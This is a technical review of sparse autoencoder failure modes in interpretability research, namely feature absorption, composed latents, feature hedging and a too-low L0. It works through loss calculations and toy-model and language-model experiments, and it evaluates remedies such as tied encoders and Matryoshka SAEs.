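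An appendix to the paper proves that absorption lowers the loss. The proof has five premises:

1. The features are perpendicular and have length one, and an input is the plain sum of the features present.
2. The child never occurs without the parent. An input contains both with probability p_11, the parent alone with probability p_10, and otherwise neither.
3. The SAE uses ReLU and has no biases. Its other latents reconstruct the other features perfectly and do not respond to f_1 or f_2.
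4. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the codes.
5. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the weights of the two latents: e_1 = f_1 − δf_2, e_2 = f_2, d_1 = f_1 and d_2 = f_2 + δf_1.

At δ = 0, each latent matches its own feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete. The codes follow from the dot products:

| Input | z_1 | z_2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1 | 0 | f_1 |
| f_1 + f_2 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f_1 + f_2 + δf_1 = f_1 + f_2 |
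| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the penalty changes. The expected sum of the two codes is p_10 + p_11(2 − δ), which falls at a constant rate of p_11 as δ grows. If the child ever occurs, more absorption always lowers the loss.

### The same proof with unit-length decoder vectors

The vector d_2 has length √(1 + δ²), which reaches 1.41 at full absorption. The proof therefore drops the unit-norm constraint, and part of the saving comes from this extra length.

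The paper does not make the following correction. Fold the length of d_2 into e_2. When both features fire, z_1 is still 1 − δ, but z_2 rises from 1 to √(1 + δ²). The sum of the codes is then

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

| δ | Sum of codes in the original proof | Sum with unit-length decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The sum still decreases all the way to δ = 1, so the proof's conclusion holds. But full absorption reduces the sum by 0.59 instead of 1, and the slope goes from −1 at δ = 0 to −0.29 at δ = 1, whereas in the original proof it stays at −1. The norm-weighted penalty gives the same corrected figures. With the toy model's firing rates, full absorption lowers the expected sum for the two latents from 0.30 to 0.27, while the original formula gives 0.25.

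If the decoder vectors have unit length and there is no decoder bias, no SAE can reconstruct these inputs exactly with a lower L1 norm than full absorption, however many latents it has. The original proof doesn't establish this, because it only compares weights along one path. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the codes is at least the length of the reconstruction. An exact reconstruction therefore has an L1 norm of at least 1 for f_1 and at least 1.41 for f_1 + f_2, and full absorption reaches both limits.

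When both features were present in the trained toy model, the child's latent had a code of 1.42. This is close to the corrected value of √2, whereas the original proof gives 1.

### Partial absorption

In that experiment the parent always had the same strength. When the experimenters let its strength vary around 1, the parent's latent no longer switched off completely:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Code of parent's latent | Code of child's latent |
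|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

*A is for Absorption* calls this partial absorption. The unit-length formula fits all three rows in which the child is present, with δ at about 0.78. It predicts a code of √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27 for the child's latent. For the parent's latent, it predicts the parent's strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative.

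The formula also suggests why absorption is only partial, with δ below 1. The child's latent adds a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. Codes can't be negative, so the parent's latent can't subtract any excess. At a parent strength of 0.75, for example, the reconstruction contains slightly too much of the parent. A larger δ would reduce the L1 penalty further but cause such errors more often.

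### Penalties that count latents

When both features are present, two latents fire for any δ below 1, and one fires at δ = 1. An L0 penalty is therefore constant until absorption is complete, when it drops by λ, regardless of the length of d_2.

Suppose instead that the encoder uses TopK with k = 1, and both features are present. The child's latent has the larger code, so TopK keeps it and drops the parent's latent. The reconstruction is f_2 + δf_1, with a squared error of (1 − δ)². Increasing δ towards 1 lowers this error, so gradient descent moves towards full absorption even without a sparsity penalty. With k = 2, both latents can fire, and absorption gains nothing on these inputs. If an input contained further features that competed for the same k places, absorption would free one of those places.

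An analysis based on L1 therefore correctly predicts where training ends up under an L0 penalty or a tight TopK limit, but not how it gets there.

### A child that sometimes fires alone

The proof assumes that the child never appears without its parent. If the child appears alone, the absorbing latent wrongly adds δf_1 to the reconstruction, with a squared error of δ². For small δ, the L1 saving is proportional to δ and the added error to δ². A little absorption therefore lowers the loss for any λ above zero, however often the child fires alone, provided the two features sometimes occur together. Full absorption needs a higher λ.

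*A is for Absorption* tested a child feature that fired with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The SAE still showed absorption, but less of it. In one run of this experiment, the two codes were 0.61 and 1.07 when both features were present, which matches the unit-length formula at δ = 0.39. With an L1 coefficient four times as high, the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present.

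In that second run, the child's latent had a code of 1.40 when both features were present and 0.70 when the child was alone. Its encoder vector also included part of the parent's direction, which the experimenters could not explain. The codes suggest this is because the encoder has to respond to the parent to produce a lower code for the child alone than for both features. If the decoder vector is (f_1 + f_2)/√2, the code with the lowest error for f_2 alone is its projection, 0.71, which gives half the squared error of a code of 1.41. An encoder vector of 0.71f_1 + 1.41f_2 with a bias of −0.71 gives 0 for the parent alone, 0.71 for the child alone and 1.41 for both.

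### Composed latents without a hierarchy

The L1 penalty can also favour a combined latent for two features that happen to occur together. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) described an SAE with three latents and three true features, of which f_1 and f_2 are common and f_3 is rare. The correct solution has one latent per feature. Till argued that training might instead produce one latent for f_1 alone, one for f_2 alone and one for the two together, leaving f_3 without a latent.

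A reader of the post worked out an encoder that does this:

z_1 = ReLU(f_1·x − f_2·x)

z_2 = ReLU(f_2·x − f_1·x)

z_3 = ReLU(f_1·x + f_2·x − 1)

If f_1 and f_2 are perpendicular and always have strength 1, exactly one latent fires in each of the three cases, with a code of 1. But the third decoder vector has to be f_1 + f_2, which has length 1.41. If that vector is scaled to unit length, the third code is 1.41, which is again 0.59 less per joint occurrence than the total of 2 for separate latents.

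This saving has to outweigh the loss of f_3. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the two common features occur together on 10% of inputs. The combined latent reduces the penalty by about 0.006 per input on average. Leaving out f_3 adds a squared error of 1 whenever f_3 occurs, but removes a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring shrinkage, the combined latent lowers the loss if f_3 occurs on fewer than about 0.65% of inputs. With the longer decoder vector, the limit would be about 1.1%, so an analysis that ignores decoder length overstates the risk to rare features.

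The encoder assumption matters even more. Without biases, no encoder can have a latent that activates only when both features are present. Such a latent must be inactive on f_1 alone and on f_2 alone, so its dot product with each must be zero or negative. Its dot product with f_1 + f_2 is the sum of those two, so the latent would also be inactive when both features are present.

A tied encoder cannot implement the composed solution, even with biases. The latent that reconstructs f_1 alone must have f_1 as its decoder vector, and the projection of an input onto f_1 is the same whether or not f_2 is present, so this latent would also fire on the pair. The composed solution therefore needs both biases and an untied encoder, whereas absorption needs only an untied encoder, because f_2 never occurs without f_1 and so detecting f_2 is enough to detect the pair.

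*Broken Latents*, a December 2024 post by researchers who had worked on *A is for Absorption*, reports that an untied SAE learned a composed latent in a toy model. The model had four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each firing independently with probability 0.2, and the SAE had eight latents. The SAE learned all four features, a duplicate of one, and a composed latent for two others. When those two features occurred together, only the composed latent fired. The remaining two latents died. A tied SAE trained on the same data learned the four features, and its four spare latents died.

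A wider SAE therefore does not necessarily solve the problem that Till described. If two features occur together in varying proportions, training may assign extra latents to different mixtures of them before it assigns one to a rare feature. Till suggested this could explain why wider SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* had more and more latents for the word "the" in text about particular subjects. Each latent could represent the sum of a general "the" feature and a feature for the subject.

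As a remedy, Till proposed penalising decoder vectors that point in similar directions. A reader quickly tested such a penalty on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. It lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at an L0 of about 17 or 18, but this test can't show whether the resulting latents are closer to the true features.

### Whether the data determine the features

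Calling these latents wrong assumes that an SAE should find the features the experimenter used, but the data may not uniquely determine those features. In the first absorption experiment, the inputs that involve the parent contain either f_1 or f_1 + f_2, always at the same strengths. Two features that never occur together, g_1 = f_1 and g_2 = f_1 + f_2, could produce identical data, and the absorbed solution would then be correct.

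Varying the parent's strength removes this ambiguity, because g_1 and g_2 at fixed strengths could no longer produce the data. Absorption weakened in that experiment but did not disappear, so the objection explains only part of the toy result.

Readers raised a similar objection to another toy experiment, in which every input combined one of two x features with one of two y features, like a colour and a shape. A small network stored the x features in opposite directions along one axis and the y features in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. SAEs with unit-length decoder vectors, trained on the network's activations, mostly learned diagonals such as x_1 + y_1. When the x and y features in each input were always equally strong, every input lay on a diagonal, so the diagonals could reasonably be considered the true features. One of the experimenters accepted this.

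The experimenters also drew the strengths independently between 0 and 1, so that the inputs filled a square. The axes then described the inputs better than the diagonals did, because only the strengths measured along the axes were independent. Yet the SAEs found the diagonals even more consistently.

The L1 penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn composed features instead of the independent ones. If unit-length latents lie along the axes, the codes for features of strengths a and b sum to a + b, which averages 1. If they lie along the diagonals, the codes sum to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The penalty is therefore about 6% lower for the diagonals, although the independent features lie along the axes.

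This preference holds even with a tied encoder, because any two of the four diagonals are perpendicular or opposite, so tied projections without biases compute their codes exactly. A penalty on similar decoder directions can't separate the two solutions, since the angles between the diagonals are the same as those between the axes. The experimenters tried two versions of such a penalty, and neither helped.

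By the same calculation, the true directions give the lower loss once inputs with only one feature make up more than about 22% of the data. The experimenters tried 50% and 75%, and their SAEs found the true features more often than before, but not reliably. Some of these failures therefore happened because training didn't find the solution with the lower loss, and changing the penalty might not prevent them.

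### Tying the encoder to the decoder

A tied encoder rules out full absorption in the form found above. If the parent's latent has f_1 as its decoder vector, its code for f_1 + f_2 is 1, so it still activates when the child is present. Tying the weights in the four-feature toy model removed absorption, and the SAE recovered every feature.

It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the true features had cosines of about 0.1 or −0.1 with one another, but the reconstruction was no longer exact because the overlapping features interfered. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, ties the weights and accepts a possible loss of reconstruction quality. It mentions preventing absorption as one benefit.

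*Broken Latents* explains the effect of tying as a preference for perpendicular latents, since a tied SAE has no other way to reduce interference between them. But perpendicular latents need not be the true features. A tied SAE without biases can also reconstruct f_1 and f_1 + f_2 exactly with the decoder vectors (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and (f_1 − f_2)/√2. The costs are:

| Input | Sum of codes, true directions | Sum of codes, rotated directions |
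|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| f_1 + f_2 | 2 | 1.41 |

The rotated directions have a lower average loss than the true directions if the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. In the four-feature toy model, the child is present in 20%, so the true directions have the lower loss. Above 41%, the true directions remain a local minimum if λ is small, and training may still find them. But tying that works at one firing rate may not work at others.

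*Broken Latents* then trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found patterns that resembled absorption. To find out how this could happen, it returned to toy models and varied the number of latents. Tied SAEs still recovered a parent feature and its two children correctly when they had more latents than features, but failed when they had fewer.

The failing example had 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, ranging from rare and strong to common and weak, and SAEs with five latents. When the features fired independently, both tied and untied SAEs represented the five that contributed most to the squared error. The experimenters then made one of the weaker features, which had no latent, a parent of two of these five. In the tied SAE, each child's latent now included part of the parent and a negative part of the other child. The negative parts probably compensate when both children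 fire, since the parent would otherwise be added twice. All five latents were still perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues later called this kind of mixing "feature hedging" and traced it to the reconstruction loss.

The distribution of each mixed latent's codes had several separate peaks. A latent fired strongly when its child feature was present and weakly when only the parent was. This suggested penalising any overlap between a latent's decoder vector and inputs on which its code was below 70% of its recent maximum. With this penalty, the SAE recovered all five features.

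When the parent was the feature that contributed most to the error, the extra term gave clean latents for its children but left the parent without one. The researchers also struggled to make the method work on language models, and suspected that the peaks there overlap too much to separate. In the toy model, the peaks are distinct because every feature has a fixed strength, so the method's success probably depends on that simplification.

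### Families with several children

A parent feature usually has more than one child, and several children can be active at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the L0 penalty above which representing such a family by one shared direction lowers the loss. They also call this absorption, but in their case the parent's latent replaces the children's, whereas in the four-feature toy model the child's latent takes over part of the parent.

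In their model, child i has the vector u_i = v + αr_i. The parent direction v and the vectors r_i all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. When k children are active, the input is the sum of their vectors, so the parent direction has strength k. There are two ways to represent it:

- One latent per child gives an exact reconstruction with k active latents, at a cost of λk.
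- A single latent for v, with a code of k, misses the differences between the children. The squared error is α²k, so the total cost is α²k + λ.

The single latent is cheaper when λ is above

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5 and three active children, the threshold is 0.375. With only one active child, the single latent never gives a lower loss. The formula therefore does not predict the absorption in the four-feature toy model, where the parent has one child.

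The result also depends on the L0 penalty. The vectors u_i have length √(1 + α²), which makes no difference when the penalty only counts latents. Under an L1 penalty with unit-length decoder vectors, three separate latents need codes of about 1.12 each when α is 0.5, for a total of 3.35. The single latent needs a code of 3. Using it therefore reduces the penalty by only about 0.35λ, compared with 2λ under L0, so λ would have to be more than five times as large as under L0 for the single latent to give a lower loss.

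Zhang, Yuan and colleagues first checked the formula on synthetic data with 30 combinations of family size and α². For each combination, they compared the two costs on 20,000 samples and recorded the penalty at which the single latent had the lower cost on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. All 30 results were within 5.3% of the prediction. This check uses the same costs as the derivation, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for a range of values. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and they switched at roughly the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions were all families of 16 children, where the SAE kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

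They then looked for the same effect in public TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160m. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how much better the decoder vectors matched a family's shared direction than the directions of its members. The theory predicts that this difference correlates negatively with the family's threshold, since families with a higher threshold should rely less on a shared direction. After controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. On new families, with the method fixed in advance, it was −0.605 and −0.914. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these values (p = 0.002).

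Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had originally registered a different test, which measured how often the same latent was the strongest for all members of a family and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The result was +0.41, in the wrong direction. They attribute this to family size, because the same latent is more likely to be the strongest for all members of a small family by chance. They developed the second measure afterwards and computed the shared direction differently for each layer. At layer 11, the version used for layer 6 did no better than random groupings (p = 0.108).

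The new families are a fair test of the second measure, and they make it unlikely that the correlations are an accident of the first 50 families. They give less support to the formula itself, because TopK SAEs have no λ and the number of active children in ordinary text is unknown. The correlations therefore test only the order of the families, not the value of λ_c. In another experiment at layer 6, adding either the shared direction or a child's direction to the activations raised the model's preference for the parent word by the same median amount, 0.0523. This shows that directions within the family affect the model's output, but it doesn't distinguish the parent's direction from those of its children.

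## Mixed features when latents are too few

When a feature has no latent of its own, training an SAE mixes part of that feature into the latent of a correlated one. This is called feature hedging, and it gets worse with fewer latents, unlike absorption, which gets worse with more. The squared error causes hedging, so it occurs even without a sparsity penalty. Hedging affects a latent's encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, whereas absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

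### One latent between two features

Chanin and colleagues state both simplifying assumptions for their loss curve, which uses a single tied latent d with length one and no bias. The features f_1 and f_2 are the same perpendicular pair as in their trained example, but f_2 now occurs only with f_1. The plotted loss is lowest when d points between f_1 and f_1 + f_2.

A short calculation gives the exact direction. The code is d·x, so the squared error on an input is ‖x‖² − (d·x)². Averaged over inputs, this is

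E‖x‖² − dᵀMd,

where M, the second-moment matrix, is the average of xxᵀ. The error is lowest when d is the top eigenvector of M, the unit vector for which dᵀMd is largest. Let p_10 be the probability of f_1 alone and p_11 the probability of both features. In the coordinates f_1 and f_2, the rows of M are (p_10 + p_11, p_11) and (p_11, p_11), and the angle θ between d and f_1 satisfies

tan 2θ = 2p_11 / p_10.

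| p_10 | p_11 | Angle from f_1 | Cosine with f_2 | Error at d = f_1 | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.8° | 0.29 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40.3° | 0.65 | 0.300 | 0.046 |

These are the two pairs of probabilities in the paper. An earlier post by Chanin and colleagues gives the minimum as the root of a quadratic equation, which leads to the same angles. The latent exactly matches f_1 only if f_2 never occurs.

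In the first row, turning d towards f_2 adds a squared error of 0.08 whenever f_1 is alone, but cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.45 whenever both features are present. Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones, so the turn lowers the average error even though f_1 occurs alone three times as often as the two occur together.

The two assumptions do not create this mixture, because neither restricts what a single latent can reconstruct.

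Hedging of this size barely lowers recovery scores. At 16.8 degrees from f_1, the latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. The latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain f_1, so its firing score from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* would be a perfect 1.

### Why the L1 penalty hardly helps

Without a bias, the average L1 penalty is λ times the dot product of d with the mean input. For the first row of the table, the mean input is 0.4f_1 + 0.1f_2, which lies 14 degrees from f_1. The penalty is largest when d points in that direction and is nearly constant around it. With λ = 0.1, the value used in the paper, turning d 16.8 degrees from f_1 towards f_2 raises the penalty from 0.040 to 0.041 and lowers the error by 0.030. The penalty moves the minimum less than 0.2 degrees further from f_1. The optimal encoder bias for one latent, −λ/2, lowers the loss equally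 at every angle in this range, so it does not move the minimum.

An L0 penalty would not affect the angle, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a clean one.

### The missing decoder bias

The hand calculation leaves out the decoder bias, which the trained SAEs have. This omission completely changes the answer for independent features but makes little difference for hierarchical ones.

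In the earlier example, f_1 and f_2 fire independently with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so they occur together on 5% of inputs. The second-moment matrix therefore has a positive entry for the pair, and its top eigenvector lies 31.7 degrees from f_1. The model without a bias predicts strong mixing, but the trained latent matched f_1 exactly.

With a decoder bias, the SAE can subtract the mean, so the best direction depends on the covariance matrix instead of the second-moment matrix. For independent features, the covariance between f_1 and f_2 is zero, so the best direction is f_1 itself. The best bias is 0.2f_2, which matches the training result.

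The paper reports SAEs trained on four relationships between the features, with f_1 firing on 25% of inputs in each. The predictions below follow from applying the two matrices to the paper's firing rates and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Relationship | P(f_2) with f_1 | P(f_2) without f_1 | Predicted cosine with f_2, no bias | Predicted cosine with f_2, decoder bias | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
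| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0 | No f_2 |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.24 | f_2 component about a quarter of the f_1 component |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Slightly less f_2 than in the hierarchical case |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.35 | Negative f_2 component |

The covariance matrix matches the training results in every row. The second-moment matrix is right only for the hierarchical row, the case the paper analyses by hand. It predicts more mixing for positively correlated features than for hierarchical ones, the reverse of what the post reports. It also gives the wrong sign for anti-correlated features, because strengths are never negative, so the matrix has no negative entries and cannot give a negative component.

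Hedging therefore depends on whether f_2 is more or less common when f_1 is present, as well as on how often they occur together. Chanin and colleagues describe the decoder bias as a latent that is always on, which makes it the parent of every other feature. In a toy model without this bias, the ordinary latents show some mixing that the bias would otherwise absorb.

### Where ReLU limits the calculation

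The covariance calculation allows negative codes, which ReLU sets to zero. Shifting the decoder bias backwards along d and raising every code by the same amount can sometimes make the codes non-negative without changing the reconstructions.

In the first three rows of the table, d has no negative component. The shift can then give an empty input a code of zero and every other input a code of d·x, which is never negative. ReLU therefore leaves these codes unchanged, so the calculation is exact for the squared error.

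In the anti-correlated row, an input with f_2 alone has a projection of −0.35. To keep its code from being clipped, a bias has to raise all codes by 0.35, so the latent would fire even on empty inputs, which increases the L1 penalty. Alternatively, the latent can fire only when f_1 is present, at a constant strength. The best decoder vector then points along the difference between the average input with f_1 and the average input without it, which is f_1 − 0.1f_2. Its cosine with f_2 is only −0.10. This version has the lower loss once λ is above about 0.02. The prediction that the cosine is negative is therefore firm, but its size depends on λ and on what the encoder does with inputs that contain only f_2.

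With positively correlated features, the paper's SAE hedged at an L1 coefficient λ of 0.001 but learned f_1 cleanly at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a strong penalty discourages a mixed latent because it also fires on f_2 alone. That is true of a tied encoder without an encoder bias, but an untied encoder could respond only to f_1 while the decoder vector still pointed along f_1 + 0.1f_2. A similar calculation shows that this lowers the squared error by about 0.002 per input and adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty, so the mixed solution would still have the lower loss at λ = 0.1. Either training did not find this improvement or some detail of the loss differs from the plain formula. For hierarchical and anti-correlated features, raising the penalty did not remove the mixing in training either.

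Adding a second latent allowed the SAE to recover both features exactly at the low coefficient of 0.001, whether their correlation was positive or negative.

### Changing the error measure

Since squaring causes the trade-off, the post also tried the unsquared length of the error. For the hierarchical pair, the average length is p_11 when d = f_1 and p_10/√2 when d points along f_1 + f_2. It is higher at angles in between if f_1 occurs alone more often than with f_2, so the clean direction, f_1, is best whenever p_11 is less than about 0.71p_10.

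Unsquared error has several local minima, so the experimenters trained with squared error first and then switched to unsquared error, a method they call snap loss. Snap loss removed hedging from all the single-latent examples, and the decoder bias went to zero. In a model with 20 features and five latents, it worked when the features without latents fired about 10% of the time but failed at 15%. It also failed for a parent feature that never occurred without at least one of its 14 children, as the formula would suggest for p_10 = 0. On Gemma 2 2B, snap loss made no noticeable difference. Hedging there could be too severe for the method or too slight to show up in the benchmarks, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

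### Measuring hedging in language models

When the features are unknown, researchers can't directly check which ones a latent mixes. Chanin and colleagues instead test what happens when an SAE gains latents. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing latent.

Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

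1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
2. Train both versions further on the same text.
3. Normalise all decoder vectors to length one and subtract each original latent's vector in the unextended SAE from its vector in the extended one.
4. Measure the length of this difference within the space spanned by the new decoder vectors.
5. Subtract the corresponding length for 64 random vectors, then average over the original latents.

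A result above zero means that old latents moved along the new directions more than chance would explain. The measure uses decoders because absorption by a new child latent should change only the parent's encoder. Scaling the decoders to unit norm for this measurement removes changes in length and does not constrain training.

The experiments included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but hedging degrees are reported only for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, hedging was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixtures of positively correlated features. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow width did. Layer had no large effect.

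The hedging degree depends on how many latents the experimenter adds. For an SAE with 8,192 latents, it rose with the number of new latents up to about 250. The measure would also count a latent that changed direction because a broad concept had split in two. It is better suited to comparing SAEs than to estimating how much of a given latent comes from other features.

In one example, the experimenters added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to fire on CSS style sheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The attribute can link other files too, so the old latent resembles a parent of the new one.

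The earlier post grew an SAE from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. Between 40% and 50% of the change in existing decoder vectors lay in the space of the new latents, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same dimension. The share fell as the SAE grew.

The decoder bias was a less reliable sign. If it holds the average of every feature without a latent, it should shrink as the SAE gains latents. Its length shrank until the SAE had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew. The experimenters suggested an explanation based on adding many random vectors, but said they were very uncertain about it.

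### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still hedge if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared an SAE's L0 with the true L0, the average number of features present in each input.

Their small toy model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f_0, is correlated with the other four, which are otherwise independent. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. At 1.8, even an SAE initialised with the correct features moved away from them:

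- When f_0 was positively correlated with the other features, their latents gained a positive part of f_0.
- When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative part.
- When it was zero, there was no mixing.

The other four features, which were uncorrelated with one another, did not mix in either case. Lowering L0 from 2 to 1.7 increased the amount of f_0 in the latents, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

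The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a stated true L0 of 11. (The listed firing probabilities, which fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, add up to about 9.9, a difference the paper does not explain.)

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, most severely those for common features |
| 11 | All features correct |
| 18 | Many latents correct, others mixed |

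At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. A plot of reconstruction error against sparsity, the usual way of comparing SAEs, would therefore make the trained SAE look better, even though its features are wrong. This gap applies only below the true L0.

Starting training with L0 too low was also harder to correct than starting with it too high. The SAE recovered the true features when L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11, but when L0 began at 2, many latents were still wrong after it had reached 11.

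### What a low L0 has in common with a narrow SAE

An appendix to the paper proves that a low L0 favours mixing, again for tied, unit-length latents without biases. In its example, f_1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, f_1 and f_2 occur together on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. The proof fixes the second latent at f_2 and rotates the first. When both features are present, the first latent must reconstruct the input alone, like the single latent analysed above. Mixing f_1 and f_2 in a ratio of 3 to 2 lowers the average error from 0.4 to 0.154, close to the minimum of 0.153 given by the eigenvector calculation.

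But a better solution exists if the second latent can also vary. If the decoder vectors are f_1 and (f_1 + f_2)/√2, the error is zero, because the second latent has the larger projection whenever both features are present. These are the decoder directions of full absorption. The example therefore confirms that the best latents are mixed, and shows that the best mixture is absorption. It also shows that absorption can still occur with a tied encoder when only a limited number of latents can be active at once.

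A second theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent i fires while feature j is present but feature j's latent is excluded. Adding a little of f_j to latent i then reduces the error in proportion to the average product of the two features' strengths. This reduction requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so the theorem would predict mixing between independent features, yet the trained SAEs showed none at zero correlation. The theorem also can't explain negative mixing, because the strengths are positive by assumption and so is their average product. This contradicts a remark after the proof that anti-correlated features reverse the sign of the average product.

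The missing decoder bias probably explains both discrepancies, as it did for the single latent. The trained SAEs have a bias, which can supply the average amount of f_j that f_j's own latent leaves out. Adding f_j to latent i then helps only if more than this average is missing when latent i fires, and subtracting it helps if less is missing. This predicts the right sign of mixing for correlated features and little or no mixing for independent ones, although competition between latents could leave a small effect.

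Width and L0 also interact. In an SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Even then, they contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. Setting L0 correctly therefore removes only the mixing that a wrong L0 causes.

### Looking for the right L0

Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their decoder vectors more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors as a guide to choosing L0. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11. The test would miss the diagonal latents found in the earlier toy experiment with x and y features, as would a penalty on similar decoder directions.

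On Llama 3.2 1B, the average cosine had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range but rose sharply at low L0. In both models, this rise began just below an L0 of about 200, which was also where small groups of latents classified text most accurately. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100. Because the average cosine and the classification test agree, it is plausible that many of these SAEs are too sparse, but the average cosine can't identify the exact best L0.

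JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps partly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 close to the true one across a wide range of penalty coefficients.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the Matryoshka SAE, which combines several widths in one dictionary. The latents are ordered, and training uses a series of prefixes, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full set. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, and the loss sums the squared errors of these reconstructions.

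The hierarchical pair from the start of this section shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first latent is a prefix by itself, f_1 is active alone on 30% of inputs, and both features are active on 10%.

| First latent | Average squared error of the prefix |
|---|---|
| Absorbed: f_1, but silent when f_2 is present | 0.200 |
| Clean: f_1 | 0.100 |
| Hedged: 16.8° from f_1 | 0.070 |

In a prefix with one latent, the absorbed latent has the highest error because no later latent can reconstruct what it misses. The prefix is a single-latent SAE, so its error is lowest at the hedged direction rather than the clean one. Hedging is worse in the full dictionary, because a clean pair of latents can reconstruct everything, while a hedged first latent leaves an error when f_1 is alone. Training on the sum of the losses therefore compromises between the hedged and clean directions.

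Bussmann and colleagues tested a toy model with 20 perpendicular features arranged in a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept its parent latents active when the child features fired, and its decoder vectors matched the true features apart from small overlaps. When Chanin and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents on the same toy model, the first three latents clearly contained parts of the child features. The original experiment drew its prefix lengths at random for each batch, so its latents were not divided into such distinct levels, which may have made the mixing harder to see.

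Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, and measured absorption with the task of identifying a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. None of these measures tests for hedging, so they show the benefit of the trade-off more fully than its drawback.

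### Balancing the two errors

Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder vector, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each prefix by a weight β, so that the two effects can cancel. Setting β to zero for every inner prefix gives an ordinary SAE, and setting it to one for all of them gives the standard Matryoshka SAE.

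The toy model has a parent feature that fires on 25% of inputs and three child features, each of which fires on 15% of the inputs where the parent fires. The single inner prefix contains only the parent's latent. With the weight β set to 0.25, the SAE still represented all four features almost perfectly after training. Every run started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is nearly stable at the right weight, but not that training would find it from a random start.

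The balance also depends on the children being equally common. When they occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

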